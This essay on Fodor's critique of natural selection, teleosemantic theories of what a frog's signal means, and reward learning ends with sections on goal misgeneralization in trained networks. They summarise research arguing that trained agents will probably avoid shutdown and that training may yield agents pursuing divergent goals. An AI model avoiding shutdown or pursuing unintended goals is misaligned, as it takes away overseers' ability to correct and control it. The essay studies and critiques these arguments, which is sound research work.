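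Fodor's critics accept part of his argument. Papineau, reviewing the book for Prospect, agrees that natural selection is in a sense "blind" to the difference between traits that always occur together. But he points out that many other traits don't always occur together. Organisms with helpful traits tend to leave more offspring than organisms without them, so helpful traits generally spread, even if a useless trait, such as a noise, sometimes spreads too. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes a similar view in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*. If swift foxes also have smooth tails, evolution does nothing to separate the two traits unless one becomes a disadvantage. A biologist who wants to know whether the speed or the tail helped has to find out by experiment, which Harnad regards as normal science.

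### One death, then a thousand

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *It Got Eaten* how selection can favour one of two linked traits even if only the biologist, and not selection itself, separates them. He starts with a single death. Suppose that an animal's outer colour can take two forms, and that the same genes also determine the colour of an internal part that nobody ever sees. A predator spots one of the animals because its outer colour shows up against the background, and eats it. We can tell whether it died because of its outer colour, its inner colour or both without a theory of evolution, by asking what each colour does in the animal's life. It died because of its outer colour, since the inner colour had no effect on whether the predator saw it.

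The same cause can affect many animals. If conspicuous animals keep dying young because predators see them, and offspring inherit their parents' colours, the better camouflaged form will become more common, and so will the inner colour that goes with it. Godfrey-Smith then describes the whole sequence without the word "selection", which could suggest an agent who chooses, and the explanation loses nothing. Animals with one outer colour had more offspring because it hid them from predators, and their inner colour spread because they passed it on as well. Blackburn, Coyne, Kitcher, Lewens and the biologist Steven Rose took the same approach in a joint letter to the London Review of Books, quoted on the blog Unspeak. They described a variant that differed from the rest of an ancestral population in ways that improved its reproductive success, and didn't need to mention anything that selects.

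Godfrey-Smith's example also changes the role of counterfactuals. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that a process in the actual world can't respond to what would have happened if two traits had occurred separately. But we worked out what killed the animal by looking at what its colours did, and from that we concluded that it would have died even if its inner colour had been different. For Godfrey-Smith, the counterfactual summarizes causal knowledge we already have. Sober makes a related point about a woman who slips on a banana skin. Even if "her slipping caused her to fall" implies that she would not have fallen if she hadn't slipped, it still describes something that actually happened to her.

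Fodor asked what makes the counterfactuals true if neither intentions nor laws of selection do. The counterfactuals are true because of how the traits affected the animals that had them.

### Whether a definition can explain anything

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought the causal definition made the theory empty. If being selected for is the same thing as causing reproductive success, then saying that a trait was selected for because it caused success only says that it caused success because it caused success. They compare this to explaining why John is unmarried by saying he is a bachelor. They also wanted a mechanism by which a trait's causing success leads to selection for it.

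Block and Kitcher replied that no biologist had ever asked for such a mechanism. In their view, if dark colour helps moths to reproduce, then there is selection for dark colour, and no further step connects the two. Sober agrees, because he takes them to be the same thing. In a talk at Santa Barbara, Fodor answered that a telephone ringer is by definition something that incoming calls cause to ring, but that this doesn't remove the need to explain how a call makes it ring.

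Fodor is right that explaining why a telephone rings requires an account of the wiring between the call and the bell. The corresponding account for a moth would describe how its colour affects what birds see and eat. Biologists can supply that account, but not an extra mechanism that takes over after the moth's colour has saved its life.

The charge of emptiness also rests on a mistake about what the theory explains. The theory explains why almost every animal in a population now has a heart by saying that hearts kept earlier animals alive and that their offspring inherited them. That hearts helped their owners is a separate fact from hearts becoming common, since hearts would have helped without becoming common if offspring had not inherited them. The objection works only against someone who says that pumping helped animals survive because there was selection for pumping.

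### How much the theory needs laws

Claims about particular causes would have been enough for Sober's argument, but he also defends general laws of selection. Fodor doubted that such laws exist because a trait that helps in one setting can harm in another. Sober replies that Fodor was looking for laws of the wrong form. "Small animals do better than large ones, other things being equal" fails as a law because it leaves out the environment, which includes the weather, predators and the animals' other traits. A law of selection has to include these as variables, just as the law of gravity includes masses and distances.

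Fisher's model of the sex ratio does have a place for them. In the version that Sober gave in 2008, some parents have equal numbers of sons and daughters, while others have more daughters, and the model predicts selection for having equal numbers. Suppose that 15 couples each have two sons and two daughters and another 10 couples each have one son and three daughters. The next generation contains 40 males and 60 females. If it produces 120 offspring, each male has three on average and each female has two. The two kinds of couple can therefore expect different numbers of grandchildren:

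two sons and two daughters: (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 10

one son and three daughters: (1 × 3) + (3 × 2) = 9

The calculation also shows which trait causes the advantage. If all the couples with equal numbers had spotted coats, spots would spread too, but they play no part in the reasoning that leads to the tenth grandchild. Selection here comes from the mixture of males and females in the population itself, which undermines the claim that Darwinian explanations must start from the outside environment.

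Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that mathematical models only work out the consequences of idealized assumptions and do not reveal causes. A biologist has to check whether mating in a real population is random, but if the assumptions hold, the model explains why parents of sons have more grandchildren. Sober argues that the model counts against Fodor whether or not laws have to be empirical. If they do, the model is not a law but still supports counterfactuals, so Fodor is wrong that only intentions or laws could do so. If they don't, the model is a law of selection, so Fodor is wrong that there are none.

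The more serious worry is that such laws have nothing in common. Fodor compares being selected for with being rich. People become rich by inheritance, luck, robbery and many other means, so he thinks there could be no theory of getting rich as such. Sober accepts that selection for an even sex ratio and selection for altruism have little of substance in common, but he denies that a theory needs such a common element. Physics has separate laws for gravitational and electrical forces, and a shared set of laws about how forces affect motion. Evolutionary theory similarly has "source laws" about what causes selection and "consequence laws" about its effects.

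One of the consequence laws bears on Fodor's first premise, that the theory can't explain how common a trait is without the notion of selection for it. Suppose that individuals meet in pairs and that an altruist gives up an amount of fitness *c* to provide a partner with a benefit *b*. Altruism will probably spread if

r > c/b

where *r* is the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish individual's partner is. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 4, *r* has to be more than 0.25. When altruists meet other altruists 70 per cent of the time and selfish individuals meet them 40 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.3, so altruism should spread. Sober notes that this rule compares average fitnesses and so concerns only selection of altruism. It explains something, though less than we would learn from an account of which trait made the difference.

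None of this yields a single law that covers every trait, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were not persuaded. When the biologist Douglas Futuyma pointed out that the effects of enzymes also depend on context, they replied that enzymes obey general equations because all the relevant factors are molecular, whereas the factors in selection range from genes to whole ecosystems. They may be right that evolution will never have such equations. That would limit how general the theory can be, but it would still be true that hearts spread because they pumped blood.

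### What the causal reply leaves undecided

Blackburn and Lewens both held that a trait is selected for if it causes reproductive success, and yet Blackburn credited only the polar bear's camouflage, while Lewens credited its whiteness as well. Neither had made a mistake about bears. They were relying on different comparisons, which are easier to see if we imagine moving the bears as well as dyeing them:

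| | On snow | On dark rock |
|---|---|---|
| White bear | hidden | conspicuous |
| Dark bear | conspicuous | hidden |

Lewens compares the two bears on snow, where being white makes the difference to success. Blackburn uses hares and ptarmigan to compare all the cases in the table, and only matching the background helps in both places. So an experiment can separate being white from matching the background, but this does not show that only one of them was selected for. Sober defines selection for a property by what causes success in a given population, and since these bears lived on snow, whiteness counts as a cause.

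Unlike thumping, whiteness helps an animal survive. A white coat makes a bear match the snow, which keeps seals from noticing it, so the bear catches more seals and raises more cubs. Each of these is a cause of the bear's success, so on Sober's definition there is selection for being white, for matching the snow and for being hard to notice. This causes no difficulty when two traits contribute separately, as whiteness and warm fur might, because there can be selection for both. But whiteness and camouflage are stages of a single process, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was the real cause.

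By Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. White fur is therefore an adaptation for hiding, but hiding is not an adaptation for having white fur. White fur also helped bears catch seals and feed their cubs, so it is an adaptation for those things too.

Perhaps we should examine the seals as Fodor examined the filter. If seals notice whatever stands out from its background, then contrast plays the causal role that size plays in the toy, and a white bear on dark rock would frighten them. If they flee from anything dark, that bear would not frighten them. On snow, both kinds of seal would flee from the same bears. How the seals' eyes work is a definite fact, but counting the surviving bears on snow would not reveal it. The causal account can take us no further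 than this, though this is further than Fodor allowed. Even if the seals respond to contrast, a bear on snow still avoids contrast by being white.

Experiments also can't separate two descriptions of the same property. "White" and "the colour of snow" may be two names for one colour. If so, there is no further question about which of them helped the bear, and no reason to use one rather than the other in a causal account. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *fodor and piattelli palmarini on natural selection* makes this point with an old puzzle. You know your father and you don't know the masked man, but the masked man may still be your father, because the difference lies in how you describe him. Pumping and thumping are different properties, though, and so are being white and matching the background, so the post is wrong to suggest that Fodor's whole problem is of this kind.

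## What the frog's signal is about

Sober's causal account of selection lets biologists say that hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for making noise, but a theory of content needs more from the frog's history. Many things helped ancestral frogs eat, and the theory has to identify which one the signal from the eye to the tongue is about. Three separate problems make this difficult, and writers on the subject often conflate them. Philosophers call all three indeterminacy problems, although each begins as underdetermination.

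### Three problems with one name

Fodor's problem of local coincidence arises for his frog, and for a game-playing network that earns reward by reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Some coinciding properties have no effect. If every fly in the pond happened to hatch on the north bank, a frog that caught flies would also catch things from the north bank. Others are artificial combinations such as "fly or pellet", which applies only to the flies if the pond has no pellets. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga follows the philosopher Kim Sterelny in replying that Fodor could just as well have asked about "fly or flying pig". Any account of nature has to explain why "fly" is a better category than that, so it is unfair to demand the explanation from theories of content alone.

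A different problem arises when several properties contributed to selection along one causal chain. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture. Better food made them healthier, quicker to escape predators and more attractive to mates, so they left more offspring. As with the polar bear's camouflage, there was selection for every one of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch and eat them, and the food helped it breed. The properties in such a chain need not always occur together. Even if half the small dark things in the pond had been drifting seeds, the look of a fly and its food value would both have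 contributed to selection whenever a frog ate a fly.

The third problem, which comes from Fred Dretske, is that the same signal has near and far causes. Certain ocean bacteria do badly in oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to low-oxygen sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it up into water with more oxygen and die. This is a mistake if the magnets are there to indicate where oxygen is low, but not if they are there to indicate the direction of the local field. The bacteria detect low oxygen (the far condition) by detecting the field's direction (the near one), so selection for detecting one was also selection for detecting the other. A second detector would not help, because if the bacteria could also sense light, the near condition would become "magnetic north or dim light".

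The same question arises for human perception. We see a chair by the light it reflects, but we take it to be a solid object across the room, or we would not walk over and sit on it. Dretske proposed that an animal's state is about the distant object if the animal can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes would cover them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics dispute whether this works. The proposal also seems to imply that innate perception can never be mistaken, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

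### What the causal test can settle

Sober's test rules out properties that made no causal difference. In Sober's toy, a small ball of a different colour still reaches the bottom, so colour was not a cause. Likewise, the frogs would have eaten just as well if the flies had hatched on the south bank. But as *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) explains, the test cannot choose between the links of a causal chain. Frogs with the same eyes would have starved if flies had not been small, dark and moving, and also if flies had not been nutritious. The test identifies both properties as causes but does not determine which one the signal is about. Nor can it choose between near and far causes, since a frog goes hungry whether we remove the fly or block the light coming from it.

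Many defenders of teleosemantics have nevertheless used a version of the test to fix content. They argue that if small dark things had not been flies, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever flies did look like, such as red triangles. The frog's connection with flies therefore seems more robust than its connection with dark things, which suggests that the signal means "fly". The argument can be extended to conclude that the signal means "food", because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something that was.

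In 1995, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths objected that the same argument would make every signal in nature mean "something fitness-enhancing here", because if food had not enhanced fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did. They thought the mistake was to treat descriptions at different levels as rivals. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy, and we can sensibly ask which property was selected for. The answer is warmth, because a warm, light coat would still have spread, and a cold, heavy one would not. But we cannot sensibly ask whether the coat was selected for warmth or for enhancing fitness, since it enhanced the bear's fitness by keeping the bear warm.

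Goode and Griffiths concluded that the frog's signal has several contents, each suited to a different science. Population geneticists can describe it as detecting fitness-enhancing things, ecologists as detecting flies, and neuroanatomists as detecting moving black dots. They called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

Artiga replies that if the content depends on a scientist's purposes, then it is not the natural fact about the frog that teleosemantics was meant to find. As Artiga admits, this does not show that Goode and Griffiths are wrong, because there may be no such fact to find. Artiga's more direct reply is to their talk of levels. Red and coloured are at different levels because nothing can be red without being coloured, so we cannot imagine the case that Sober's test would require. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as it would be in a desert, and something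 can be food without being a fly. The test therefore does apply to these properties, and by that test all of them were causes. Artiga is right about this, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both deny that the test can pick out a single content.

Artiga has a stronger objection to the argument from robustness. Suppose flies nourish frogs through a certain protein. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have switched to other prey that contained it, or they might have kept eating flies and adapted to whatever else flies provided. Which would have happened depends on whether the other prey were poisonous or too fast to catch. The argument from robustness therefore implies, very implausibly, that whether a frog's signal today is about flies or about the protein depends on the speed of animals that frogs have never hunted.

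Shapiro uses foraging theory to argue that the signal is about food, since the frog's problem is getting enough to eat. Ecologists use the same generalizations for animals that hunt by sight, by smell and by echo. They predict, for example, that a predator will ignore poor prey when richer prey is plentiful. If they could describe prey only by what sets off each hunter's senses, they could not state one generalization that covers all these animals. This is a good answer to Fodor's 1990 claim that any coextensive description will do. But it shows only that ecologists need to talk about food. Vision scientists state their own generalizations in terms of size, contrast and movement, and we can't tell from foraging theory alone which vocabulary gives the content of a signal inside the frog.

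The benefit to the animal cannot decide the matter either, as Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows with an imaginary creature called Democritus. A mechanism in its brain switches on whenever something orange and round is near, and Democritus then grabs the thing and eats it. Most such things are peaches. Suppose that its ancestors ate 100 of them, of which 90 were peaches worth 5 units of fitness each and 10 were something else that cost 1 unit each. We can describe the mechanism as a peach detector that was right 90 times and wrong 10 times, or as a detector of orange round things that was right every time, for an average benefit of 4.4:

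peach detector: (90 × 5) − (10 × 1) = 440

orange-round detector: 100 × 4.4 = 440

Changing the labels doesn't change the meals, so the total, which is what selection responds to, stays the same. Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that a content close to what triggers the signal makes the signal true as often as possible, while a content close to the benefit makes each true signal worth as much as possible. The main theories differ over which of these matters.

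### Food, because the tongue needed it

Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's signal is about frog food. She treats every representation as a message that a producer makes and a consumer acts on. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only if there was danger at about the time and place of the splash, so that is what the splash means. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, which exists because it fed earlier frogs. For it to feed them in the usual way, there had to be something a frog could eat where the tongue struck. Once the signal had occurred, the thing's colour made no difference to whether the frog got fed.

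This rules out near causes as the content, because neither reflected light nor a pattern on the retina fed the frog. It also allows a signal to be wrong most of the time. A splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough of the others saved lives. The frog's signal also doesn't have to mean that there is oxygen in the air, even though the frog needed oxygen too. Several of Millikan's interpreters point out that the oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs, so this signal in particular didn't have to match it.

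The hardest cases for Millikan's method involve conditions that vary. An infected fly may kill the frog, and so may a crow near it. Flies helped ancestral frogs breed only if the flies were uninfected and no crow was nearby, so the method seems to include both conditions in the signal's content. Neander makes the same objection about male hoverflies, which dart after passing shapes in search of mates. A chase produced offspring only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If these conditions belong to the content, a male misrepresents the world whenever he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat.

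Millikan replied that the producer of a signal must be able to do its part, and that the hoverfly's eyes cannot have the function of signalling fertility because they receive no signs of it. Martínez answers that the signal carries information about fertility in the ordinary sense that fertility is more likely when the signal occurs. Suppose that one in ten of the shapes that pass a male is a female hoverfly, that 80 per cent of females are fertile, and that the detector fires at every female and at 5 per cent of other shapes. A passing shape then has an 8 per cent chance of being a fertile female, but a shape that sets off the detector has about a 55 per cent chance, even though the detector does not distinguish fertile females from infertile ones.

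Millikan's more exact reply is that the signal raises the chance that a hoverfly is female, but does not raise the chance that a female is fertile, which is 80 per cent with or without the signal. Martínez objects that, among hoverflies of both sexes, the signal also raises the chance that the fly is a fertile female, so the result depends on which comparison we choose. Millikan's comparison seems more natural, because it isolates what the detector itself can distinguish. But among small dark moving things, the frog's signal does not raise the chance of food, because the frog responds to all of them. If this kind of comparison shows that the hoverfly's signal is not about fertility, it should also show that the frog's signal is not about food.

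Goals raise a similar difficulty. David Papineau, another founder of teleosemantics, holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. A person's desire for food leads to bodily movements, then to eating, then to the absorption of nutrients and eventually to better prospects of having children, and all of these effects helped to preserve the desire. Papineau's solution was to analyse the person into working parts until the desire appears as a single part, and to say that the desire is for its most immediate effect at that level. This excludes nutrients and children. It is less clear that it excludes bodily movements such as reaching for food, which come before eating.

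### A small dark thing, because the eye responds to nothing else

Neander argues that the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a sensory system can have the function of responding to something, which means being caused by it to go into a certain state. The frog's visual pathways were selected because small, dark, moving things caused them to produce the signal. They cannot have been selected for responding to food value, because no frog's eye ever did so. A fly and a pellet that look and move alike affect the eye in the same way.

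Infections and crows are then no longer part of the content, since the frog's eye never responded to their absence. Fewer of the frog's responses also count as mistakes. A healthy frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, and Neander finds this natural, because the frog's visual system is working as it evolved to. People with healthy eyes often make mistakes, but she attributes these to learning and inference, which can produce false conclusions even when the method is sound. On her theory, the frogs that misrepresent are mostly damaged ones. A frog with an injured thalamus, a part of the brain that helps process vision, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

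Near causes pose a harder problem for Neander than for Millikan, because light on the retina also causes the signal. She therefore adds the condition that if there was selection for responding to one thing as a means of responding to another, the signal is about the second thing. The frog's eye responded to light as a means of responding to small dark objects, not the other way round. Responding to small dark objects was in turn a means of getting food, but Neander can answer that the signal isn't about food because the eye never responded to food, in her causal sense of "respond". Some critics doubt that the extra condition fits her basic idea. The philosopher Peter Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in other cases, probably including some cases of smell.

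Because the theory requires that a state's content be able to cause the state, it also cannot cover thoughts about the future, such as a thought about tomorrow. Neander offers the theory only for sensory states, so this is not a counterexample. But goals are about things that have not happened yet, so her account of the frog's visual signal cannot by itself explain what a goal is about.

### The kimu

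The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu as an objection to Millikan. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that puts their brains into a certain state whenever they see red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hilltop escape them.

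Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly see red and want to see it. Neander's theory agrees that the state is about red, because red causes it. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, because their absence made climbing useful, and nothing in a kimu's brain is about red. Pietroski suggests testing this by planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu will eagerly join the snorf. Kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

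Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, and argues that animals could not represent anything hidden without this distinction. A tortoise, for example, could never think that there was food ahead, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people do climb hills for the view, and to explain what the kimu do, we need the reason that moves them, which may not be the best one available.

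The flag does not refute Millikan outright, because she can say that the kimu make a fatal mistake about where the snorf are. Still, with or without the flag, we can predict where a kimu will go just by knowing where it sees red. The snorf explain why there are so many kimu that like red, but what a kimu wants when it sets off up the hill is a different question, and Pietroski seems to be right about that.

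### Both properties, or the kind that unites them

Nicholas Agar combines the two answers. The frog's detector evolved because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because these were food, so Agar takes the signal to mean "small, dark, moving frog food". Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* proposes a related combination for signals between animals. It keeps Millikan's requirement that a signal's content be a condition under which the response is beneficial, and adds that the content must also be one of the things that normally cause the animal to signal. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call, they run up into the trees, which helps against a leopard but would expose them to an eagle.

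Agar has trouble limiting which properties enter the signal's content. If food value enters because it contributed to selection, so should being free of poison. Artiga objects that the signal would then be about a black, non-poisonous, nutritious, fitness-enhancing insect, which is not how any scientist would describe it. A theory needs to give plausible contents as well as definite ones. Neander pointed out that a theory on which every mental state meant "Today is Tuesday" would have no trouble with indeterminacy. Withrington's causal requirement would exclude being free of poison, but Agar could not adopt it without also excluding food value, since neither property ever caused a frog to snap.

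Martínez thinks Democritus's signal is about a natural kind rather than any one property on the list. The mechanism behind the signal could evolve only because a visible property, being orange and round, regularly occurred with a useful one, being nutritious. They occurred together because peaches come from peach trees, which grow from peaches. Some philosophers of science, following Richard Boyd, define a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. By this definition, the cluster Democritus encounters is the natural kind *peach*, so Martínez concludes that his signal is about peaches and, similarly, that the frog's is about flies. He requires the smallest cluster that includes the relevant properties, because a larger one might include too much. If the whole earth were a single self-regulating system, for example, its iron core could be part of the content.

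Artiga objects that light patterns on the retina also occur regularly with food, and nothing in this method keeps them out of the cluster. Artiga also objects that animals can presumably represent some things that are not clusters of this sort, such as the colour red. Artiga therefore uses Millikan's method to list the candidates, which removes the light, and then chooses the property that best explains why the others occur together. The main example is the dragonfly, whose brain has neurons that fire only when a small target moves across its view in a particular direction. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it has wings. Artiga's method also works for bees that fetch water to cool their nests. Being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools things, so the bee's state is about water, which is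 also how scientists describe what the bee is looking for.

This is the most promising attempt to find one natural answer, but it relies on a simplified example. Dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and being a mosquito does not explain why aphids are nutritious. Artiga accepts that the content is then "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on, which we might roughly translate as "bug". Real frogs have a varied diet too. The method still excludes pellets, since they never fed a frog, so the signal can still be wrong. But the method no longer picks out a single natural kind, which was what made the answer attractive.

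### Four contents from one history

The contents differ in what they count as a mistake. Suppose that a frog snaps at a pellet, then at a small dark moth that it can eat, and then, after a brain injury, at a large pale worm that it can also eat. Suppose too that its ancestors ate only flies, as philosophers usually pretend:

| Theory | What the signal is about | Pellet | Small dark moth | Large pale worm |
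|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | mistake | correct | correct |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | mistake |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Natural-kind theories | a fly | mistake | mistake | mistake |

Every theory implies a definite verdict on each snap, but no two theories agree on every snap. *How Frogs See the World* proposes choosing between such theories by asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. It argues that Millikan's theory fails in the frog's case, because the content it assigns includes being food but leaves out being small, dark and moving. Explanatory fit is a better test than intuition, but scientists describe the frog in more than one way. Theories of vision usually hold that animals represent a thing's visible features before anything deeper, which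 favours Neander's theory. Yet Withrington points out that Lettvin and colleagues, who made the original recordings, wrote of bug detectors and of frogs that any small moving object could easily fool. A pellet can fool a frog only if the frog's signal is about something more than size, colour and movement.

Bergman observes that the two sides have not even agreed on what a correct answer would look like, and takes this as evidence that such simple signals have no determinate content. Whether or not that is so, knowing more about the frog's history would not end the dispute. Millikan and Neander could agree about every fly that a frog ever caught, how it affected the frog's eye and how many offspring the frog had. Millikan would still read the content from what the tongue needed, and Neander from what the eye responded to. Philosophers argue for one or the other of these two ways of assigning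 content based on what they want content to explain, such as how the eye works, why the frog snaps or how snapping has kept frogs alive.

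## Why training leaves more than one goal open

In a note to *Against Darwinism*, Fodor remarks that "what is selected for" is a lot like "what is reinforced". Both phrases create intensional contexts, so the fact that a rewarded animal had some property doesn't imply that it was rewarded for that property. The note extends his whole argument from evolution to learning.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the term "reinforcement" for the effect of reward on behaviour. As a behaviourist, he wanted to explain learning without mentioning mental states. On his theory, an animal at first responds to its surroundings more or less at random, and rewards strengthen the responses they follow. *What Darwin Got Wrong* opens by calling this theory and the theory of natural selection "virtually identical". Both processes begin with random variation and filter it by its results, and neither filter involves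 a mind. Both are also local, meaning that only events that actually happen can make a difference. A reward that an animal would have received for something it never did cannot strengthen its habits. Godfrey-Smith thinks "identical" is a stretch but accepts that the analogy is real.

Fodor took his argument against Skinner from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Darwin was wrong?* (2009), a blog post by a philosopher who had heard Fodor debate Kitcher, reconstructs it with a rat that gets food for pressing a bar whenever a bright red triangle appears. The rat learns to press the bar, but every figure it responded to was red, bright, triangular and closed. If Skinner's theory implies that the rat learned to respond to all of these properties, it is probably false, since the rat may well ignore a dull blue circle, which is also closed. If the theory allows that the rat learned to respond to only one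 of them, the complaint is just that the theory doesn't identify which, as with Fodor's polar bear. An experimenter can show the rat a blue triangle and see what happens, but the theory fits either result, and each such test removes some candidates and leaves endless others.

Training a network by reward is closer to conditioning than to evolution, because a single learner changes as the results come in. It is also a better test of Fodor's argument than conditioning or evolution. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that Darwin's theory doesn't explain how selection filters traits, and they thought Skinner's account of how reward filters habits was false. For a network, we have the full equation for the filter, so we can check which differences it responds to.

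### Two reward functions in one corridor

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. A network starts in the third cell and moves one cell left or right at a time. In training, a coin always lies in the fifth cell. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the network reaches the coin or the right-hand end, or after four moves. One engineer writes a reward function that gives 1 when the network reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. Another writes one that gives 1 when the network reaches the right-hand end and 0 otherwise.

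Both engineers make rewarded moves more probable by a standard method called the policy gradient, which changes the parameters after each episode:

new θ = θ + α × Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and α for the step size. The policy π gives the probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the gradient of that probability's logarithm. Gₜ is the return, the total reward from move t to the end of the episode. The sum covers every move in the episode.

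Suppose the engineers start with the same parameters and use the same random numbers to choose between moves. Their networks then make the same first move and arrive in the same cell. That cell contains the coin if and only if it is the right-hand end, so both reward functions give the same reward. This is true of every later move too, so the two episodes have the same returns and produce the same update. The second episode therefore begins with the networks still identical. However long training lasts, the engineers will end up with networks that have exactly the same parameters.

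The same argument applies to any method that uses the reward function only to score what the network did. It would fail if the training program also gave the network a description of the reward, such as an instruction to fetch the coin. Without such a description, complete logs of the two engineers' training would be indistinguishable, so nobody could use them to show that the network was pursuing the coin rather than the end.

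The two runs still differ causally. One scoring program checks for the coin and would have given no reward if somebody had taken it away, while the other would have given the reward anyway. On a causal account like Sober's, this is a difference in what the reward was for. But the difference is in the scoring program, and it had no effect on the network. Anyone who uses it to assign goals must say that two networks have different goals even though they have the same parameters and would do the same things in every possible situation. Some defenders of teleosemantics would accept this, as they accept that Swampman has no thoughts.

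### What the rewards did not determine

Now shrink the network to two parameters. One of them, *b*, pushes it to the right wherever the coin is. The other, *w*, pushes it towards the coin. The probability that it moves right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

where *x* is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if the coin is to the left. In training the coin is always to the right, so only the sum of *b* and *w* affects what the network does. For the same reason, every update changes *b* and *w* by the same amount, and the difference between them stays exactly as it was at the start.

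Suppose that network A starts with *b* = 1 and *w* = −1, and network B with *b* = −1 and *w* = 1. At first both move right with a probability of 0.5. Given the same random numbers, both might go right, left, right and right again, which takes them to the coin. Each move to the right adds 0.5 to the sum in the update and the move to the left subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1. With a step size of 0.1, all the parameters rise by 0.1, and both networks now move right with a probability of 0.55. After much more training of this kind, *b* and *w* might add up to 4 in each network. If someone then puts the coin in the first cell, the two networks part company:

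| | b | w | Chance of moving right, coin in fifth cell | Chance of moving right, coin in first cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Network B | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

Once the coin is moved, network A heads for the right-hand end and network B heads for the coin, although both made the same moves in training and received the same rewards. So the rewards did not determine what a network would do in the new situation. There was still a fact about what each network would do, and we can calculate it from that network's parameters.

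Fodor asked what could make it true that one trait and not another would have succeeded if the two had not occurred together. If the question is what makes it true that a network would do one thing and not another, its parameters are an obvious answer. Fodor also observes that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's kind of behaviourism identified mental states with dispositions because dispositions depend on what would happen as well as on what does. Fodor opposed that view because he thought that states with different contents could cause the same behaviour. The two numbers in the example hardly amount to a goal, and even for a large network it remains an open question whether a disposition to approach coins is enough for having coins as a goal. But the example does show that "the network has neither goal in particular" doesn't follow from "the rewards fit both goals".

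### The goals that fit a training history

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the goals that training leaves open the training-compatible goal set. They represent a goal as a reward function that assigns a number to every state the agent could be in. The set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action was the best one available in each state it visited in training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, a more elaborate version of the corridor. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

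Even for the corridor, the set of reward functions that fit the training is large. The network and the coin can each be in any of five cells, which makes 25 states, and training covers only the five in which the coin is in the fifth cell. If we keep the rewards for those five and give each of the other 20 states a reward of either 0 or 1, we get 2²⁰ reward functions, or just over a million, that fit the training equally well. Most of them don't correspond to anything anyone would call a goal. The set also includes functions that would have given different rewards in training but make the same moves best, such as one that gives 10 for the coin.

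Krakovna and Kramar also hold that we can rearrange the rewards of unvisited states without leaving the set. This is true of the corridor, because nothing the network does can move the coin, but it is not true in general. If a visited room contains a door that the agent never opened, a large enough reward behind the door would make opening it the best action, so the agent's actual behaviour would no longer be optimal.

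Krakovna and Kramar use the set to argue that a trained agent will probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. If the agent could reach *n* states to which it could keep returning, and later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones, then under their assumptions at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent. To turn this proportion into a probability, they assume that the agent learns some goal from the set and is equally likely to learn any of them. They present this as a simplification, and it is a drastic one. In the corridor, the result depended on the starting parameters, and in larger networks the architecture and the training method make some solutions much more likely than others.

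Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every distribution used in training. A rival goal diverges substantially from the rewarded goal if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the rival does very badly by the rewarded goal. They prove that a training procedure may produce an agent that competently pursues a substantially divergent rival goal in new situations if the environment is ambiguous between that goal and the rewarded one, and the procedure may produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

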